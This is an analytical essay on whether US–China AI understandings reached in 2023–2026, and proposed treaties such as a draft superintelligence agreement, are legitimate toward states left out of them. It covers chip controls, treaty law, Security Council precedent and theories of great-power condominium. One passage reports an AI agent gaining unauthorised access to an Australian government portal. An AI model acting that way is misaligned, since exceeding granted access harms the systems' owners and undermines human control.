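# The legitimacy of great-power AI agreements toward excluded states

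## What has been agreed on AI, and who was not asked

The United States and China, the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), have reached a handful of understandings about its risks since 2023. The most concrete came out of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington on 23–25 September 2026, when he and President Donald Trump agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for handling AI incidents. The other 191 members of the United Nations had no say in the terms. This was a great-power AI agreement, meaning an understanding about AI risks or rules made by one or a few of the most powerful states, whether or not it is legally binding. An excluded state is one that such an agreement affects but that had no say in it, even if it may join later. Whether a few governments have any right to settle such matters for the rest is a question of legitimacy. Its urgency depends largely on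 what they have settled, which so far is not very much.

The U.S. and Chinese governments issued separate statements after the Washington summit, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report, quotes the operative sentences of both. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", in which the two sides will compare their thinking on the "risks and benefits related to SI". It promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and said the two countries will set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The statement from China's State Council is nearly the same, but it uses "AI" in place of "SI" and places the next exchange "in November". It also says that the two sides agree to establish the dialogue, while the American statement treats the dialogue as already established.

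"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, though researchers usually use the word for machines far more capable than any human. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two sides agreed to use the new term. The Chinese account does not use it. The label makes no practical difference, but the mismatch is a reason to check any reported agreement against both governments' accounts.

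The larger gaps are in how the channel would work, which neither government spelled out. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would warrant using it, or what each side would have to tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff it or what would follow an alert. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), described the Chinese foreign ministry's one-page statement as light on details and reported a plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communications. Trump had gone into the summit with modest aims, writing in a post quoted by Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026) that he expected AI to be a big topic but wanted "to leave it exactly where it is".

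### The record from 2023 to 2026

In November 2023, at Woodside, California, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that officials should meet about the risks of advanced AI. The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024, in the first talks on AI between the two governments. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry, and the meeting produced no joint statement. In its account of the meeting, China also called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, a position slightly at odds with the bilateral arrangements it has made since.

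Biden and Xi made the first substantive commitment in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House readout, and China's official summary included the same point. The commitment is narrow and had no means of verification, but the two governments described it the same way.

Next, during Trump's state visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. The American presentation of the visit focused mainly on trade, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) advertised what it called historic deals for American workers, farmers and industry. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai was more hopeful about AI, arguing that the meeting had moved the subject into a more pragmatic framework for strategic dialogue. The American and other specialists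 in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from Stanford University's DigiChina forum, were uncertain how much the new channels would achieve.

Officials held a first session in September, just before the Washington summit, which is why both summit statements refer to the "next" exchange. China's commerce ministry placed that session under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who also negotiate tariffs, were therefore in charge. The session was the first only within that framework, since the Geneva talks had taken place two years earlier. Bessent hoped to begin work on protocols for the main AI risks, and named runaway AI agents and non-state actors, according to the Hong Kong report *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* in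 信報財經新聞.

Bessent gave a fuller account of the agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November 2026. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarised the plan as sharing testing methods and creating a direct alert channel for serious incidents. A longer version of the story, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), adds that Bessent expected the two sides to compare practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". The dialogue was also meant to prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. These are all exchanges of views and methods, and none would oblige either government, or anyone else, to hold back a model.

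Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the accounts of what they agreed differ more seriously. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Bessent telling CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview, he said the commitment was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a single drone choosing a target, but the second could exempt that drone as long as a person had approved the campaign it belonged to.

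China's published account supports neither version directly. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This describes what Xi wants for AI in general, and the readout mentions no agreement on military use. Trump told NBC that the two leaders favoured some minimal guardrails but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The evidence for the Shenzhen understanding is therefore mainly one participant's oral description. The understanding may well be real, but this description is weaker evidence of a commitment than the matching texts from Lima.

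It is unclear whether the dialogue itself met in November. Bessent had expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance it, but neither the Xinhua readout nor the Reuters account of Bessent's interview mentions a session. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a 24 November opinion piece on what the dialogue should discuss next, includes a photo caption that still listed the session as planned for November. If officials did meet, these accounts record no result. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

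### Restraint, information, and rules for others

These understandings affect outside states differently, depending on what they require and of whom. Under some, the parties restrain themselves; under others, they exchange information; and under a third kind, they set rules that other states must follow.

The Lima statement is an agreement of restraint, in which each government limits what it will do with its own forces. The Shenzhen understanding is one too, if it is what Bessent described. Other states benefit if the promise holds, since an accidental nuclear exchange would harm them too, and a state does not normally need others' permission to restrain itself. Self-restraint can still hurt an outsider, such as an ally that had counted on the capability its protector gives up. But that ally's complaint is about harm or broken reliance, since the parties have not claimed any authority to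 tell it what to do.

The dialogue and the incident channel belong to the second kind. Two governments are free to talk to each other, just as they are free to restrain themselves, but AI incidents can also affect other countries. According to the report that quotes both September statements, an AI agent from the American company OpenAI gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June 2026. Had the channel existed then, it could have given China warning of the American company's failure, but Australia would not have been part of it. The published sentences about the channel name two parties and make no provision for passing a warning on to a third.

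Australia seems no worse off than before the channel existed. It has its own ties to Washington, and a line between the two countries that build the most capable systems is better than none. But Australia has no say over the decisions that come with such a channel, such as what counts as an incident and when the two governments may keep one to themselves. Those decisions affect other people's exposure to risk, even though they impose no duty on anyone outside the two countries.

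The United States and China have no publicly known AI agreement of the third kind. Several research groups have drafted treaties that would limit the most advanced systems everywhere. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that stricter regulation of the most advanced AI would require the two countries to cooperate. Neither government has endorsed any such proposal, and Trump said in Shenzhen that strong regulation of AI was unacceptable, according to BigGo Finance.

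Talks about misuse could still lead China and the United States quite naturally from exchanging information to making rules for other countries, even if neither set out to do so. Bessent's list for the dialogue included non-state actors, and Xi told Trump in September that the two countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". A criminal or terrorist group that misuses a model has to operate from some country, and often that country will be neither China nor the United States. If the two powers agreed that nobody should release certain models openly, or that every data centre should check who its customers are, the agreement would do little unless other governments enforced it too.

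Outside AI, the United States and China have already gone some way towards setting rules for other countries. After the Washington summit, both declared that no country should charge a toll on international waterways, a reference to the Strait of Hormuz, and that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. On AI, the United States makes rules with foreign reach by itself. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, its Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. The owners of those data centres must adjust their business to a decision their own governments had no part in. The measure shows that a state with control over key supplies can impose rules abroad without other states' agreement, though it is not an example of joint rule, because it is unilateral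 and aimed at the other party to the dialogue.

The problem of legitimacy grows from the first of these kinds of arrangement to the third because each involves more authority over other states. A state that binds only itself exercises no authority over others. Two states that decide who learns of a danger have some influence over others' safety. States that decide what technology others may build or use are governing them, and need a reason that those others could accept. An arrangement's legitimacy deficit is the gap between the authority it exercises over a state and the grounds that state has to accept that authority. The deficit is small for the agreements now in force, but could be very large for the ones that researchers and some company leaders want.

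### What legitimacy means

Legitimacy has two senses that are easy to confuse. In the normative sense, a body is legitimate if it has the right to make rules for others. A fairly elected town council that rations water in a drought has that right, even if half the town wrongly believes that someone rigged the vote. In the sociological sense, a body is legitimate if the people under it believe it has the right. People in a company town may believe for decades that the mine owner has the right to act as their judge, even if he has done nothing to deserve that belief.

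An AI agreement can have sociological legitimacy, meaning that states accept it, even if the great powers had no right to decide, and it can lack that acceptance even if they did. Acceptance affects whether an agreement works, since states that regard it as an imposition will comply slowly or look for ways around it. But it does not prove that the great powers had the right to decide, because a government may go along out of fear of losing access to chips, or because it has not worked out what it would lose under the agreement.

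A second distinction, from the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf, is between input and output legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from the participation or consent of those affected. The General Assembly's first resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, in March 2024, had a fair amount of it, because any member could take part in the negotiations and the text passed without a vote. Output legitimacy comes from good results for those affected. If an upstream country builds a dam and the yearly floods stop, the farmers downstream have a reason to accept the dam even though nobody consulted them. That reason would be weaker if the dam also left them short of water in summer, and they might reasonably want a say in how much water it releases.

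By these measures, the September agreement has almost no input legitimacy beyond its two parties. The timing made this rather visible. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that AI had been a major topic at the General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, just before Xi's visit. Yet the arrangement that could actually carry a warning came out of a meeting between only the US and China.

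The case for the incident channel's legitimacy has to rest on output, meaning whether someone uses it well. It is too early to say much about that, because there is no public record yet of anyone using it. Meanwhile, the two governments have begun to make larger claims. In Shenzhen, according to Xinhua, Xi said that the international community as well as the two peoples had welcomed the new relationship between the countries. Xi, who represents one of the two parties, was claiming sociological legitimacy on behalf of everyone else, and the readout offers no evidence for it. In New York, Bessent spoke of reconciling competition with "the responsibilities of leadership". Leaders do have responsibilities to those they lead, but the phrase assumes the normative point, which is that someone gave them that role.

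### The states outside

Excluded states differ in what they stand to lose and in how far they can make themselves heard.

Allies of the United States, such as Japan, South Korea, Australia, Britain and most of the European Union, have the best access. They can lobby Washington before a meeting and ask what happened afterwards. But this access depends on American goodwill and gives them no claim on Beijing. Their security is also the most affected by what the two leaders say about military AI. If the Shenzhen understanding governs "major" operations, it could govern those that American forces conduct from allied territory or alongside allied troops. The governments of those allies would have learned of the understanding from a television interview.

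Middle powers have real economic or diplomatic weight but cannot match the leading AI powers alone. India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia are examples, as are several of the allies just named, since the groups overlap. Their large markets, skilled engineers, energy and sites for data centres give them bargaining power. A rule they refused to apply would have serious gaps. They also have the most to lose from a rule that froze the present ranking, because some still hope to build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), or at least to avoid renting it indefinitely from American or Chinese firms.

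Poorer states with little compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI, are in the weakest position. Most of them could not break a limit on frontier training if they tried, so for now such a limit would barely constrain them. They are concerned about access to models that others build, on terms others set, and about harms they have few means to detect or repair. A hospital network in a poor country is no safer from a runaway AI agent than one in California, and its government probably has fewer people who could deal with the damage. These states are also the easiest to leave out of an agreement, because it can work without their cooperation.

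Russia fits none of these descriptions. It is a nuclear great power with no part in the US–China talks on AI, and after Shenzhen Trump spoke hopefully of a three-way meeting with Xi and President Vladimir Putin. Adding Russia would enlarge the talks without including any of the states described above.

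## How an agreement between two states reaches the rest

A pact between the United States and China imposes no legal duties on other states. Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets out the general rules for treaties, provides that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights "for a third State without its consent". A third state is one that is not a party to the treaty. The United States has never ratified the convention, but it accepts much of it as customary law, meaning rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it.

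An outside state must consent much more clearly to an obligation than to a right. Under Article 35, it takes on an obligation only if the parties meant to create one and it accepts expressly in writing. Under Article 36, it is presumed to assent to a right until it indicates otherwise. Suppose Washington and Beijing signed a treaty that gave every country a right to hear of serious AI incidents. Australia could rely on that right without signing anything, but if the treaty also required every country to inspect its data centres, Australia could ignore that requirement. Article 38 allows for a treaty rule to become binding on outsiders as custom, but this takes widespread practice by other states and is usually slow.

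This protection covers very little beyond legal duties. A government needs nobody's consent to stop selling chips to another country, or to make its cloud companies close that country's accounts. If two governments control something scarce and agree on the conditions for supplying it, every buyer has to take those conditions into account. The US–China understandings reached so far set no such conditions, so existing proposals are the best guide to how a stronger pact might work.

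### Three designs

The most detailed design is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). The researchers, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, fear that superintelligence, in their sense of the word rather than Trump's, would lead to human extinction. Their treaty would delay it until people know how to build it safely, which could take decades. It bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP) in total, and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a declared facility that inspectors can enter.

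The agreement is governed by an Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. The council sets policy and appoints the head of a technical body that runs the agreement from day to day, and either member can veto that body's decisions. The council can also amend the treaty by consensus. Other parties may suggest amendments, but their approval isn't required, so a state that joined would be consenting to terms that two other states could later rewrite. A state that disliked the new terms could leave on twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment.

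*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) describes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which the United States and the allies that produce advanced chips would sell them in quantity only to states that met shared safeguards. An international AI agency would help write and monitor those safeguards. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies, probably without China. This design would therefore exclude China, which would be one of the two rulers under the other design.

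In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on deterrence rather than a treaty. They argue that each superpower can already expect its rivals to sabotage any of its AI projects that might give it dominance or escape its control, a condition they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. States would also cooperate to keep AI chips away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states.

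| Design | Who decides | Who must comply | Who may join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, by consensus | Every party; a non-party loses access to chips and may face force | Any state may become a party; only the council can add council members |
| Belfield | The United States and allied chip producers | Any state that wants leading chips in quantity | Any state that meets the safeguards |
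| Hendrycks and colleagues | Each power able to sabotage a rival, acting alone | Any state whose AI project alarms such a power | There is nothing to join |

Scher and colleagues give three reasons for keeping the council so small. The United States and China do most frontier development, so an agreement can work only if it accommodates both. AI also changes quickly, and an agreement is easier to adjust when few governments have to approve the change. And because the two countries don't trust each other, each needs its own means of checking compliance. Scher and colleagues aim for global participation and expect other states with significant power or leverage to join the council. They think a coalition led by the United States and China would attract nearly every country, "even if some are reluctant".

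The first of these reasons explains why the two must be members, but not why India or the European Union must wait. The argument from speed is weaker than it looks, because much of the draft's speed comes from letting the head of the technical body change the computing limits at once in an emergency. The council has thirty days to approve the change, and a council of nine could do that too. The third reason supports American and Chinese inspectors, but not exclusive American and Chinese control. The consensus rule also gives the two members a privilege that has little to do with efficiency. The council must agree unanimously to any challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspicious site), so only Washington and Beijing could block one on their own territory. Each could still use its intelligence services to watch the other.

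### Chips and the machines that make them

Controlling chips is the most powerful way to reach outsiders, but the United States and China cannot do it alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the lithography machines that print them, and two or three firms dominate the memory that goes with them. According to Belfield, each sensitive item in the nuclear trade has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three companies. Those companies are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A US–China pact would need the cooperation of most of these governments to shut anyone out.

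Taiwan's position would be especially odd. China claims the island, so Taiwan could hardly sign as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that it instead declare itself bound without being a party, as it does with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Taiwan, which makes most of the world's leading chips, would then follow rules that China could veto, without having a vote itself.

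An excluded state cannot rely on stockpiled chips for long because, as Belfield points out, new generations arrive so quickly. Even a country that bought heavily last year still depends on its suppliers. Hendrycks and colleagues would also have chips report their location and stop working without regular authorisation. A government could then own the hardware in its national data centre and still need permission from abroad to run it. A country that Washington refuses today can turn to China's growing chip industry, but it would lose that alternative if China joined the refusal.

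Chip controls can fail through smuggling, new supply chains and methods that need less compute. Belfield judged in 2024 that smuggling was fairly small and that independent supply chains were years away. Methods that need less compute are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, what takes 10²⁴ FLOP now would take 10²² in a little over four years, and 16 H100s can perform that many operations in about a week. Their draft agreement therefore restricts research in member states as well as chips, including the publishing and teaching of prohibited work.

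### Models and cloud services

A country without advanced chips can rent time on someone else's or pay to use a finished model. The draft treaty lets non-parties do both by default, with monitoring to catch prohibited training. However, Scher and colleagues note in their commentary that members could also ban non-parties from renting chips remotely or using AI models through an online interface.

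Such a ban would need less outside help than a chip embargo, because Washington and Beijing have direct legal power over their own companies. It could also take effect overnight. But the loss would fall mainly on users who have no part in developing frontier AI, such as a hospital that uses a foreign model to read scans or a small firm that uses one to write software. Many of their governments could not threaten the pact. In those countries, the ban would add little to what monitoring already did to prevent dangerous training, so its main use would be to press governments to sign.

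Downloadable models limit that pressure. Once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), nobody can recall the copies. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained above their proposed ceiling by mid-2025, and accept that nobody can stop people from using the many with public weights. They would instead cap further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP. A government cut off from American and Chinese services could run these copies if it had enough chips.

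### Technical standards

Standards can spread to other states without any threat. Bessent proposes that the United States and China compare their testing methods. If they went further and agreed on a single test, the leading companies would build their products to pass it, and regulators in countries with few AI specialists would have good reason to copy it. Scher and colleagues foresee something similar in their plan for reaching a full treaty in stages, in which disclosure arrangements between the two powers become templates for everyone else.

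Copying may well be sensible. A small government gets a competent test free of charge, and it can still decline. But it gives up influence over what the test covers. Two governments worried about bioweapons and runaway agents might never check whether a model gives dangerous medical advice in Hausa, which could matter more in northern Nigeria.

The choice becomes much less free when a supplier ties the standard to something a country needs. Under Belfield's proposal, a state that failed to meet the safeguards could not import leading chips in quantity. Belfield expects the objection that such a system would be arrogant overreach and divide states unfairly, and names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as buyers that might resent it. Belfield replies that export controls already exist and that the agreement would at least give China a way to get them loosened. That is a fair point about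 China's practical position, but the states offering to loosen the controls are also the ones that imposed them.

If no supplier uses its leverage to support a common standard, the standard can fail just because someone else has a better or more convenient one. The European Union has a large enough market to write its own rules and expect companies to follow them. American and Chinese firms also compete with each other and may never agree on a single test.

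### Legislation by the Security Council

Unlike a bilateral treaty, a Security Council decision can create a legal duty for every member of the United Nations at once. Members consented to this in advance, though in very general terms, when they agreed in the UN Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. The precedent is *Resolution 1540 (2004)*, which the Council adopted that April to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. It ordered all states to deny support to non-state actors seeking such weapons, to pass and enforce laws against such efforts, and to control related materials and exports. Governments had six months to submit a first report.

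The great powers wrote much of Resolution 1540 among themselves. President George W. Bush called for a resolution in September 2003, and by October a draft was circulating among the Security Council's five permanent members (the P5). Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, reports in *Security Council Resolution 1540* that the five debated for months before opening the discussion to the ten elected members. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, describes a somewhat more open process. The talks were formally closed until March 2004, but drafts were deliberately leaked, and other governments and campaigners commented on them.

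The outsiders' comments had some effect. References to disarmament appeared only after the draft had gone beyond the P5, and a call to "counter" the threat became a call to "address" it. The most intrusive duty, on domestic controls, changed less. Datan found that this paragraph came from a draft of 16 December 2003, with the words "and enforce" added a few days later. The largest concession, removing a call to "interdict" suspicious shipments, was needed to win agreement from China, which already had a veto. States complained that the Council was acting as a legislature, but many accepted the resolution because they shared its aim and because talks on a treaty against nuclear terrorism had stalled. A year later, Datan reported good cooperation but also some distrust, which may have been more about the process than the result.

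An AI resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 could require every country to outlaw certain kinds of misuse and to check the customers of large data centres. Parliaments would lose the choice of whether to legislate, and poorer governments would have to find the staff to comply. A worldwide limit on training would be a much larger step. Resolution 1540 concerns people who act without "the lawful authority of any State", so a copy of it would arguably not cover an AI company licensed by its own government. The resolution also reinforced weapons treaties that most states had already joined, and no equivalent treaties exist for AI. The United States and China could not pass a resolution alone, since they would need nine of the Security Council's fifteen votes and no veto from Russia, France or Britain. Even if it passed, implementation would vary because each government would decide what counted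 as an "appropriate" and "effective" law.

### Threats against non-parties

The draft treaty conflicts most sharply with the third-state rule in its provisions on force. Under Article XII, parties may take "Protective Actions" against any state, party or not, if there is credible evidence that it is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These actions include sabotaging computers, seizing chips and attacking data centres. Article II adds a presumption that unauthorised development beyond the treaty's limits aims at superintelligence. The parties could therefore attack a non-party's data centre for exceeding limits that the state never accepted and, in law, cannot violate.

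Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone, and they base the power on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and states have long disputed whether it permits force before one occurs. A training run is much further from an attack than troops massing at a border. If the danger is as great as the drafters believe, this legal difficulty may matter little morally, but a state outside the agreement would have to trust someone else's estimate of that danger.

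The draft agreement includes safeguards against abuse. Force must be proportionate and a last resort, normally after sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. Annexation and regime change are forbidden, and the attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions on which it will stop. The Executive Council then reviews the action, but because it decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

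Hendrycks and colleagues describe threats ranging from espionage, covert sabotage and cyberattacks to missiles. These threats are mutual between superpowers, and each side has reason to limit them. A middle power might face the same threats without being able to return them. It might also be counted among the "rogue actors" who must be denied chips, because the strategy doesn't make clear who decides which small states are pariahs.

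Threats work only against projects that someone can find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect that finding one with fewer than 100 would be hard. Determined governments may also accept the punishment. North Korea, for example, left the NPT and kept its weapons programme despite UN sanctions. A nuclear-armed outsider such as India would be even harder to threaten, and a state that did sign under threat of force could challenge the treaty's validity.

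### Following a training cap outward

If the United States and China adopted the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP and its other limits, they would have a practical reason to extend them to other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. American and Chinese companies would make the largest immediate sacrifice, because they would have to stop their most ambitious work.

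The ceiling itself would hardly affect a country with no frontier laboratory, but the lower limits could. If its main university owned three servers with eight H100s each, those 24 chips would need about sixteen months of continuous work to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, by the drafters' assumptions about efficiency. But three such servers in one building are among the draft's examples of a cluster that needs monitoring, and they could pass 10²² FLOP in about five days. If the country joined, it would have to register the cluster within 120 days, and any training run of that size would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector on site. If it stayed out, it could not count on replacing the chips when they wore out. In exchange for accepting these rules, it would get the same protection from a catastrophe as everyone else, which might well be worth the trouble.

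The cap itself would constrain a middle power with a growing AI industry. A national company with 1,000 H100s might plan to train a model in the country's main languages using 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took. On the same assumptions, the run would last about five weeks. The company could therefore break the cap fairly easily, in a data centre small enough that foreign intelligence might miss it. The two powers would most need compliance from states like this.

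It would also have the strongest complaint, because American and Chinese companies could keep running and selling the large models they had already trained, while this company would have to stop before making its first. The drafters left existing models in use partly because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Models have advanced a great deal since then, and the drafters warned that AI capable of automating AI research would require controls on use as well. Such controls would reduce the incumbents' advantage, but they would also intrude further into every other country that uses the models.

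If the middle power stayed out of the treaty, it would face a presumption against any sale of chips or chip-making equipment, and perhaps sabotage if it went ahead with the run. If it joined, it could buy chips for monitored use, but it would need the council's unanimous approval to buy chip-making equipment. It could also apply for an exemption for its language model, which the head of the technical body could grant and either Washington or Beijing could veto.

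## When great-power management becomes condominium

Condominium is joint rule by two or more great powers over matters that also belong to other states. A treaty that let the United States and China veto another country's language model would come close to it, while a hotline between them would not. Much of what great powers do together falls between these two cases, and smaller states have welcomed a good deal of it, so it helps to specify where joint management becomes joint rule.

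### Hedley Bull on the role of great powers

The standard account of great-power management is *The Great Powers and International Order*, a chapter of Hedley Bull's *The Anarchical Society* (1977). Bull asked how states keep any order among themselves with no government above them, and answered in part that the great powers do some of a government's work.

Great powers manage international relations in six ways. Three concern their relations with each other: they preserve the general balance of power, avoid or control crises, and limit wars. The other three rely on their superior power over other states. A great power may dominate its own neighbourhood, agree with its rivals to respect one another's spheres of influence, or join them in a concert or condominium. The US–China incident channel is a tool for controlling crises. A worldwide limit on AI training, run by the same two governments,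 would be a form of concert or condominium.

In ordinary use, a concert is a habit of consultation among powers that settle common problems by agreement, while a condominium is closer to joint government. The political scientist Robert Jervis held that a concert arises only after a major war fought to contain a would-be hegemon. Humphreys, in *Concerts as a Mode of Ordering in World Politics*, objects that this seems to rule out building a concert to prevent such a war, which is why people worried about AI would want one.

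Military strength alone doesn't qualify a state for the role. Alexander Astrov writes in E-International Relations that, for Bull, great powers hold their position partly "by right". Napoleonic France had the strongest army in Europe, but the other states never accepted that it had a right to manage their affairs. The role therefore depends on legitimacy in the sociological sense, and great powers can lose that legitimacy without losing any military strength.

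Bull set out what great powers must do to keep their legitimacy. They should avoid spelling out the full extent of their privileges, because states officially regard one another as equals and would resent seeing the hierarchy in writing. They must not behave in conspicuously disorderly ways, and they have to satisfy some of weaker states' demands for just change. Where a strong regional power limits what they can do, they may have to accept it as a partner. A US–China pact on AI would meet the last condition if it gave India or the European Union a share in running it. The condition about conduct may be harder to meet, since a government that wants to police other countries' AI will face questions about what its own companies' systems have done abroad.

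Bull defended this arrangement, though with reservations. According to Hoffmann's *Hedley Bull and His Contribution to International Relations* (1986), Bull thought the great powers had a greater stake than other states in preserving international society. He also thought that the need for order, particularly to stop nuclear weapons spreading, must sometimes override demands for justice. But he saw that the great powers could no longer preserve international society alone, because smaller states had become better at resisting them and believed more strongly in their own equality. He wanted the great powers to take a much broader view of their own interests.

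By 1980 Bull had lost confidence in both superpowers. In his article "The Great Irresponsibles?", he argued that the United States and the Soviet Union were badly suited to the role of responsible great powers. Hoffmann summarises the charges: each believed that its good intentions made its power unthreatening, neither depended enough on the world economy, and both were self-absorbed, as very large societies often are. The United States also tended to preach its own vision to others. Bull began to hope that western Europe might become a more responsible great power, though Hoffmann thought the Europeans lacked the capacity and the will.

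The economic charge fits the United States and China less well. Both trade heavily with the rest of the world, and the most advanced chips depend on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands. Such dependence gives a great power a reason to consider other countries, but only those that have something it needs. It does little for a country that buys finished AI services and supplies none of the parts.

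### Legalised hegemony

Bull thought great powers should leave much of their privilege unstated, but the international lawyer Gerry Simpson studied what happens when they write it down. *Great powers and outlaw states* (Simpson, 2004) describes how a legal order based on "sovereign equality" has accommodated the great powers since the early nineteenth century, an arrangement Simpson calls legalised hegemony. He repeats his definition in *Great Powers and Outlaw States Redux*, where legalised hegemony requires a "powerful elite of states whose superior status is recognised by minor powers". This recognition gives the elite certain constitutional privileges, rights and duties, while its members treat each other as rough equals.

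The Concert of Europe, the system of consultation the great powers set up after defeating Napoleon, is an early example. Delegates from all over Europe came to Vienna in 1814–15 for the congress that redrew the continent's map, but Simpson remarks that the congress itself never met. The great powers settled the main questions in smaller meetings of their own.

The Concert's handling of Belgium shows how far this authority could reach. After the Belgians revolted against Dutch rule in 1830, Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia met in London, recognised an independent Belgium, declared it permanently neutral and drew its borders. When the Dutch king refused their terms, a French army took the citadel of Antwerp and British and French ships blockaded the Dutch coast. The powers also made Belgium give up territory it wanted to keep. By the standards of the time, though, the settlement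 worked fairly well. Belgium gained its independence, Europe avoided a general war over it, and the neutrality lasted until 1914.

The veto in the UN Security Council is a more formal privilege. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, Australia's foreign minister, H. V. Evatt, led a group of states that tried to limit how the permanent members could use it. Bisley (2012), in *Great Powers in World Politics*, traces the dispute to a tension the conference never resolved. The new organisation was supposed to embody the equality of states, but many delegates believed that order required special privileges for the most powerful. Evatt's group failed to limit the veto, but its members still joined the UN.

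The smaller states at San Francisco accepted the veto, which counts as recognition in Simpson's sense, but they were hardly enthusiastic. They were mostly choosing between a UN with a veto and no UN at all. Their acceptance does not fit the view of the German jurist Heinrich Triepel, whom Simpson quotes, that hegemony turns a feeling of oppression into one of "joyful subordination". Their vote on the Charter gave the veto some input legitimacy, though they could not realistically have used that vote to remove it.

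The UN's survival is some evidence against Bull's advice to keep privileges unstated. A written privilege causes resentment but also has limits that others can point to. A permanent member can block a resolution, for example, but cannot pass one alone. An informal understanding between two leaders offends fewer people at first, but it gives outsiders much less to hold them to.

### Four questions

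Bull's and Simpson's accounts suggest four questions for telling a condominium from ordinary great-power management:

1. Do the parties set rules for others, or only for themselves?
2. Do they enforce those rules jointly?
3. Can outsiders change the arrangement or leave it?
4. Do the parties claim a standing right to decide?

An arrangement that binds only its own parties is not a condominium, whatever the other answers are. *Contemporary Great Power Relations* similarly distinguishes a minimalist role for great powers, avoiding war among themselves, from a maximalist one that extends to problems of the whole society of states. But a condominium requires continuing control over others as well as rules for them. Two neighbours who break down a third's door to put out a fire act jointly on his property without permission, but they become something like his rulers only if they then keep a key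 and decide when he may light the stove.

The table applies the questions to the Security Council, the US–China record on AI, and the superintelligence treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted in 2025.

| Question | UN Security Council | US–China AI record | Draft superintelligence treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for others? | Yes, for every UN member | No | Yes, and it permits force against non-parties |
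| Joint enforcement? | Yes, unless a permanent member vetoes it | There are no rules to enforce | Yes, though a party may also act alone |
| Can outsiders change it or leave? | They can propose changes to the Charter, but any permanent member can block them | They cannot change it, and it places no duties on them to escape | They can suggest changes; leaving costs them chips and does not end the threat of force |
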